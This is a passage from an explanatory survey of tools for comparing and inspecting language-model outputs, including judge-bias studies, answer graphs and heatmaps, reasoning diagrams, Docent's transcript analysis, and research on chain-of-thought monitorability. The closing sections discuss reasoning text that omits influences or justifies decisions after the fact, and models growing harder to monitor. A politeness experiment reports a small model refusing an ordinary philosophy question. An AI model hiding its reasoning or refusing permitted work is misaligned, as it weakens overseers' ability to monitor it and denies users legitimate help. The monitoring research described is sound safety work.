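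They also showed the judges each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the first summary both times has named a different winner each time, so at least one verdict must be wrong. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves in this way on between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout, compared with 50% for random choices. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting them declare a tie and having them assess several criteria first reduced the inconsistencies by 44–65%.

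*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no effect of position in five other judges. However, that test used two identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could pass by noticing that the texts matched. Zarei and colleagues used summaries that were similar but not identical, which is closer to what a developer would compare.

Formatting had a much larger effect in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. Three judges also favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones, so changing the judge could change which model wins.

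Both studies used judges from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. Repeating a rating with the answers in the same order averages out chance variation but not a steady preference for one position, so a developer should also swap the order. In LLM Comparator, users can check whether the winning answers are simply longer or contain more lists.

### Drawing answers as paths through a graph

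Instead of scoring answers, a tool can show what they have in common. GROVE, the tool presented in *Beyond One Output*, combines tens of answers into one graph:

1. It splits each answer into tokens, which are whole words by default.
2. It links each token to the next, so that every answer forms a chain.
3. It merges tokens from different answers if they match or have similar meanings, unless this would create a loop.
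4. It joins runs of tokens that have no branches into a single label.
5. It draws each answer as a line through the labels that contain its words, with larger labels for words that occur in more answers.

For most words, the similarity score in step 3 is the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings, minus 0.05 for each place their positions differ by. The same word four places apart would score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Words such as "the" carry little meaning on their own, so the tool compares their neighbours instead. The default threshold for merging is 0.5, and users can lower it to get a simpler graph that also merges more loosely related words.

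Merging creates a problem. Suppose the model gives these two answers:

- Mara was a botanist who studied orchids
- Theo was a botanist who studied ferns

If the tool merges only the matching words, the graph starts with two names, joins at "was a botanist who studied", and splits into two plants. A reader can follow four routes through it, but the model never wrote two of those sentences, that Mara studied ferns and that Theo studied orchids. With ten such answers, each with its own name and plant, there would be 100 routes, and 90 of them would not appear in any sample.

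To guard against this, GROVE draws every answer as one continuous line. Clicking a word fades the answers that don't contain it, and selecting an answer from a list highlights its line. But all the lines from one prompt have the same colour, so where many pass through the same label, users may have to click to see which line continues where.

A tree would avoid the problem because its branches never rejoin. But a model's answers often diverge and then return to the same wording, so the team rejected the tree after trying one.

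The graph works best for short answers with similar structures, such as several translations of one line of poetry. Its lines become too tangled to read when the answers are long and varied, such as stories about Seattle.

### Is the graph better than a list?

The researchers compared the graph with a plain scrolling list in three online studies. Participants acted as game designers writing prompts for descriptions of monsters and places, and each used both displays with different sets of answers. Accuracy scores ranged from 0 to 1.

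| Task | Recruited | Analysed | Graph's accuracy minus list's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 47 | 36 | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 44 | 26 | −0.057 | −0.098 to −0.015 |
| Tell apart two sets of 20 answers | 40 | 40 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |

The graph was better for judging overall variety and the list for details. In the third study, for instance, participants had to say which prompt's answers mentioned a certain name more often, or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. They did better with the list on questions about how often names appeared, even though the graph draws frequent words larger.

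In all three studies, participants still favoured the graph when asked which display better helped them understand the range of answers. In two of the studies, that preference didn't match their accuracy. Most also liked the idea of combining the displays, as the full tool does, but the studies didn't test the combination.

The first two results are less certain because the researchers excluded 11 of the 47 people in the first study and 18 of the 44 in the second. These people didn't complete the task with both displays, in some cases because they ran out of time. If one display was harder for slower readers, excluding them could have made that display look better than it was. The third study had no exclusions.

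The diversity study also depended on what counted as a correct answer. The two sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the researchers counted the higher-temperature set as more diverse. But a small sample at the higher temperature can be less varied by chance. A model may also vary its wording without varying its ideas. When asked for a Greek god or goddess, the model kept answering Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed.

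Some participants may therefore have judged a pair correctly but been marked wrong. This applied to both displays, so it doesn't explain the graph's advantage, but the graph may show variety in wording better than variety in ideas.

### One column for every answer

Longer answers need a different kind of summary, and *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on heatmaps. Each column is one answer, each row is a property, and a darker cell means the property is stronger in that answer. The columns for each prompt or model form a block, and the blocks share the same rows so that users can compare them.

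The tool has three heatmaps, for topics, style and formatting. For topics, a program groups similar sentences from all the answers, and a language model names the groups. For style, another program counts grammatical features, such as the present tense, and looks for those that tend to occur together. For formatting, the tool counts markdown symbols.

Separate columns preserve information that an average would lose. If a topic has a strength of 1 in half the answers and 0 in the other half, the average is 0.5, the same as if every answer had a strength of 0.5. But a topic's strength in an answer comes from the one sentence that fits it best, so an answer that mentions the topic in passing can look as dark as one entirely about it.

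Alnouri and colleagues used the heatmaps to study how a prompt's politeness affects the responses. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, "According to Moore's 'ideal utilitarianism,' what is the right action?" in a rude, a neutral and a polite prompt, and collected 100 responses to each. The topic heatmap showed frequent refusals for the rude prompt, including offers to help with something else. The neutral prompt also produced refusals, which the team hadn't expected. The polite prompt consistently got an answer, with more topics and slightly more formatting. The three sets of responses didn't differ significantly in style.

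With 100 answers to each prompt, a consistent difference in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment used one question and one wording for each level of politeness, so some other difference between the prompts might have caused the refusals. Trying several rude and several polite wordings would help rule this out. The heatmap also doesn't show whether the polite answers described Moore's view correctly, because a wrong answer can cover the same topics as a right one.

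### Differences due to chance and words that never appear

Two graphs or heatmaps will differ somewhat even if they come from the same prompt and model, so a useful control is to compare a model with itself. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write 1,000 programs for each of 22 tasks, then repeated the process. For each pair of runs, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about how often each word occurs, to identify which run a program came from. On new programs, the tree was right about 50% of the time when both runs came from the same model, which is no better than guessing, and its accuracy was very high when they came from different models.

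The tool also shows which words distinguish the models. GPT-5.2 used "exist_ok", an option for creating folders, in 21,922 of its 22,000 programs, while GPT-4o used it in only 20. Wang and colleagues interpret this as greater caution in writing files, but the counts don't establish the reason for the difference. They also ignore word order, so two programs with the same words in different orders look identical, even if one works and the other crashes.

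A word that never appears in the samples may still have a meaningful probability. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TreeTracer, a tool for finding bias. TreeTracer inserts two groups of words, such as male and female names, into the same prompt and merges the answers for each group into a tree. In most of the case studies, each group had 15 words with 15 answers per word, or 225 answers in total. A word that occurs once in 1,000 answers would be missing from all 225 about 80% of the time.

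TreeTracer therefore asks the model directly for the word's probability after each prompt and averages the results for each group. If the word "she" has an average probability of 0.70 in one group and 0.10 in the other, the first group's share is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875

For the prompt "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a", the male names' share was 51.3% for "lawyer" and 68.6% for "professional". But probabilities of 0.007 and 0.001 would give a share of 87.5%, so a large imbalance can involve a word the model hardly ever uses. The tool also checks only words that appeared in at least one of the two trees. It misses rare words absent from both, as well as outputs that appear only with prompts nobody tried.

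Collecting more samples would measure a preference more precisely but wouldn't explain it. *Beyond One Output* reports that the name Elara Voss, which several models often produce, didn't appear in public records or published text before 2023. The models evidently didn't learn it from a famous person or character with that name, but their outputs don't show where the preference came from.

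## Diagrams of written reasoning and agent transcripts

Many newer language models write far more than anyone is likely to read. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought, is often long and repetitive. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It leaves a transcript of its messages, commands and their results. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. NeurIPS's announcement of a 2026 workshop, *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, describes commercial agents that run for hours or even days.

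The displays for comparing many short answers don't suit written reasoning or agent transcripts. GROVE's graph was already too tangled for varied stories about Seattle, and someone reading a long transcript usually wants to find where something went wrong.

### Turning reasoning into a flowchart

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents a web page that draws a model's reasoning as a graph. The user types a question, picks one of more than 50 models, and chooses one of six reasoning methods or lets the model choose. The page prompts the model to write its reasoning as tagged steps. A rule-based program then finds the tags and draws each step as a box.

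The shape of the graph depends on the reasoning method. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning appears as a single line of boxes. In beam search, the model proposes several approaches, continues each one, and gives every step a score between 0 and 1. The page adds up the scores along each path and highlights the one with the highest total.

In one example, the user asks how a journalist could become a book editor. The model gives a score of 0.7 to building connections in publishing, then continues in two ways:

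| Path | Approach | Next step | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance editing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| A qualification and internships | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

These scores are text the model wrote because the prompt asked for them, though they are easy to mistake for measurements. The search in Seq2Seq-Vis, by contrast, used the model's actual probabilities.

Users can change the question, the model, the method, the wording of the prompt and the amount of text in each box. They can't edit the boxes themselves; Li, Shareghi and Collier leave that to future work. The program read nearly all correctly formatted responses without error, and early feedback suggested that about 90% of users managed without help. Neither result measures whether the graph helps users find mistakes in the reasoning.

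### Editing the reasoning before the answer

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that also lets users rewrite the reasoning. It uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that writes its reasoning as free text rather than in tagged steps. GPT-4o then marks the topics and subtopics in the text, and Hippo draws them as a tree, so the tree reflects GPT-4o's interpretation of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote. For a question about where to travel during spring break, quieter beaches might appear as a branch under beach destinations.

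Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any node. Hippo also pauses where GPT-4o flags a step the user could help with, such as "Wait, what is the user's budget?" When the user finishes, Hippo replaces the original reasoning with the edited text, and DeepSeek-R1 writes its answer from there. Hovering over a sentence in the answer highlights the nodes that GPT-4o labels as related to it.

Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain version that let them edit the reasoning as ordinary text. They used both versions on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food.

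| Average rating out of 7 | Plain text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence about the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |

Participants clearly preferred working with the tree, but it's hard to say why, because Hippo also asked them questions and the plain version didn't. They rarely edited anything unless the tool prompted them. One said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." The dilemmas also have no correct answers, so the study couldn't test whether the extra confidence was justified. Seven participants said they read Hippo's final answer less cautiously than the plain version's, and seven said they read it more cautiously.

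*Vis-CoT* (2025) describes a similar tool, tested on problems that have correct answers, including school mathematics. Users delete faulty steps from a graph and add their own premises, and accuracy rose by up to 24 percentage points over versions without interaction. However, users who replace a wrong step with a correct one have solved part of the problem themselves. The gain therefore shows that corrections help, but it doesn't show that the graph revealed how the model reached its first answer.

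### What an arrow between two steps means

These diagrams display text that the model produced, so they are external views, although they look like a view of the model's thinking and resemble attribution graphs on the screen. ReasonGraph works through the ordinary servers of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with no access to activations. An arrow in a reasoning diagram shows only that one statement follows another in the text or seems to depend on it logically, whereas an edge in an attribution graph estimates an influence inside the model.

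Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 by writing 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 60 + 42 = 102. A diagram would show arrows from 60 and 42 to 102. The model may have used both products, or it may have produced 102 without them. A user could test this by changing 42 to 43 and letting the model continue. An answer of 103 would show that the written number affected the result. An answer of 102 would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have used the step or might have corrected the error.

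Hippo allows this kind of experiment because the edited reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, but the user would need to generate several answers from each version of the reasoning. The highlighted links between the reasoning and the answer are weaker evidence because GPT-4o creates them by matching passages by meaning. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the links don't indicate a causal relationship inside the model.

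### Searching through agent transcripts

An agent's transcript also contains text that the model didn't write, such as the computer's error message when a command fails because a program is missing. A transcript is therefore good evidence of what an agent did and what happened next, even when the agent's stated reasons are doubtful. But the relevant passage is hard to find, because a benchmark with 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens. Most reports reduce them to a success rate.

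Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, present a tool for this problem from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its first version had four main functions:

- Summaries list an agent's main steps and mistakes, and clicking on one opens that part of the transcript.
- In a search, a language model reads every transcript and looks for a behaviour that the user describes in words.
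- Clustering sorts the search results. A large model proposes the categories and a smaller one assigns each result to a category.
- Intervention lets the user return to a saved point in a run, change something, and let the agent continue.

Docent's users can search with a vague question and find behavior they would not have thought to count in advance. When the team asked whether GPT-4o ever did anything irrelevant to its task, Docent found ten cases where the model had got stuck and started writing nonsense, in one case about "chestnut facts".

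Transluce now recommends having a coding agent write an analysis plan instead of using the search screen, according to its page *Search and clustering*. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query selects 100 transcripts. A language model reads each transcript in a separate call and answers the same question about it, then one more call groups the 100 answers. The user can inspect every step's prompt and results, and can require the program to wait for approval before a model reads anything.

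Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) justifies this design by noting that coding agents can misread data or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that the finished report won't show these problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which can run checks over thousands of transcripts in parallel, for example to find tasks that a model refused.

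### From a success rate to missing software

In their most detailed example, Meng and colleagues investigate why some of GPT-4o's runs failed on InterCode, a set of security puzzles in which an agent must find a piece of text hidden in a computer's files. GPT-4o attempted 79 puzzles five times each and succeeded in a disappointing 68.6% of the 395 runs.

They used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, and noticed many cases where the agent had tried to use software that wasn't installed. They then grouped the missing programs by type, installed a set of them, turned on internet access and ran the benchmark again. The success rate rose to 78%, with about 37 more runs solved.

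The second run makes this finding convincing. Until then, missing software was only an explanation in a language model's summary, and the agent might have failed even with the software. But the team made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the software and the internet connection each contributed.

GPT-4o had still never solved eleven of the puzzles. The team checked these by hand and found that four were broken. One asked for the owner of an internet address that had changed hands since the puzzle was written, and two required looking at images that the agent had no way to view. The agent solved five of the other seven after small interventions, such as a reminder to look at a file named "hidden". A hint from someone who knows where the answer is gives away part of the solution, so these successes show only how close the agent had come to solving the puzzles alone.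 Still, the original 68.6% evidently depended on the test's setup as well as the model's skill.

Transluce has applied the same approach to models newer than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Transluce's *Docent Agent* finds the tasks where the newer model does worse, compares a failed run with successful runs on the same task, and checks whether the suspected mistake appears in the successful runs too. A mistake that is just as common in successful runs probably isn't the cause of the failure.

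3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page, summarises the result. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of cases, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, and the benchmark's system prompt never mentions a time limit. Transluce concludes that timeouts explain the lower score. The count of timeouts is reliable, but an agent that is stuck on a hard problem will also run out of time. The 20-point rise in timeouts is much larger than the drop in the score, so many of the extra timeouts can't have turned a success into a failure unless the newer model did better elsewhere. Running both models with a longer limit would be a more direct test.

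### Errors made by the reader

Like the explanations in feature browsers, Docent's summaries come from a language model that can be wrong. Meng and colleagues say that the summaries often contain false positives, and these make up a larger share of the flagged transcripts when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain some behaviour, and a model flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Only nine of the 59 flagged transcripts, or 15%, contain the behaviour, even though the model classified about 95% of all transcripts correctly.

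A person can remove the false positives by reading 59 passages, which is manageable. The transcript that the model missed is a bigger problem because nobody has a reason to open it. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give some idea of how many the model missed, though the sample would have to be large if misses are rare.

Citations help users check an analysis, but each step of an analysis plan can cite only the material it received. If the last step worked from summaries, it cites those summaries, and the user has to trace the citations back through earlier steps to the transcripts.

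### How complete and faithful is the text?

Written reasoning has two advantages over the internal views. It is in ordinary language, so users can read it without a sparse autoencoder or a generated label. It is also available for many models whose activations are not. Meng and colleagues could investigate GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, because they had its transcripts.

The text is often informative too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (late 2025) describes tests in which reading a model's reasoning was far better for identifying properties of its behaviour than reading only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning revealed more than shorter reasoning did.

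But written reasoning can be informative without being a full account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which means a person can follow the text, from coverage, which means the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer, and faithfulness, which means it reflects the reasoning the model actually used. The three lines about 17 × 6 are legible and leave no gap for the reader, but they would be unfaithful if the model had got 102 some other way. A diagram can make the text easier to follow and may expose a gap in the logic, but it can't add a consideration the model never wrote down.

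*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which written reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer, or justified a decision after the fact. Pang and colleagues cite one of these studies, on mathematics and coding problems, when describing a limitation of their own tool.

Whether the text will stay as informative as it is now is uncertain. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI using two indirect measures. One is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. The other is how far it can control what its reasoning text contains. They found that the first ability improves as the base model, the model before any further training, gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity:

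perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and a probability of 0.5 would lower it to 2. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning text.

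Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call both measures imperfect proxies, which matters for anyone reading a diagram. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out every step, but it may also omit a step without affecting the answer. The text is only guaranteed to contain some of the work if the model can't solve the problem without writing. The OpenAI team still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports from testing that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

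Developers may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training a model to make its reasoning more informative, which improved predictions of its behaviour on three benchmarks. That would make reasoning diagrams more useful but not necessarily faithful, because a text can help a reader predict what a model will do without describing the process behind it.
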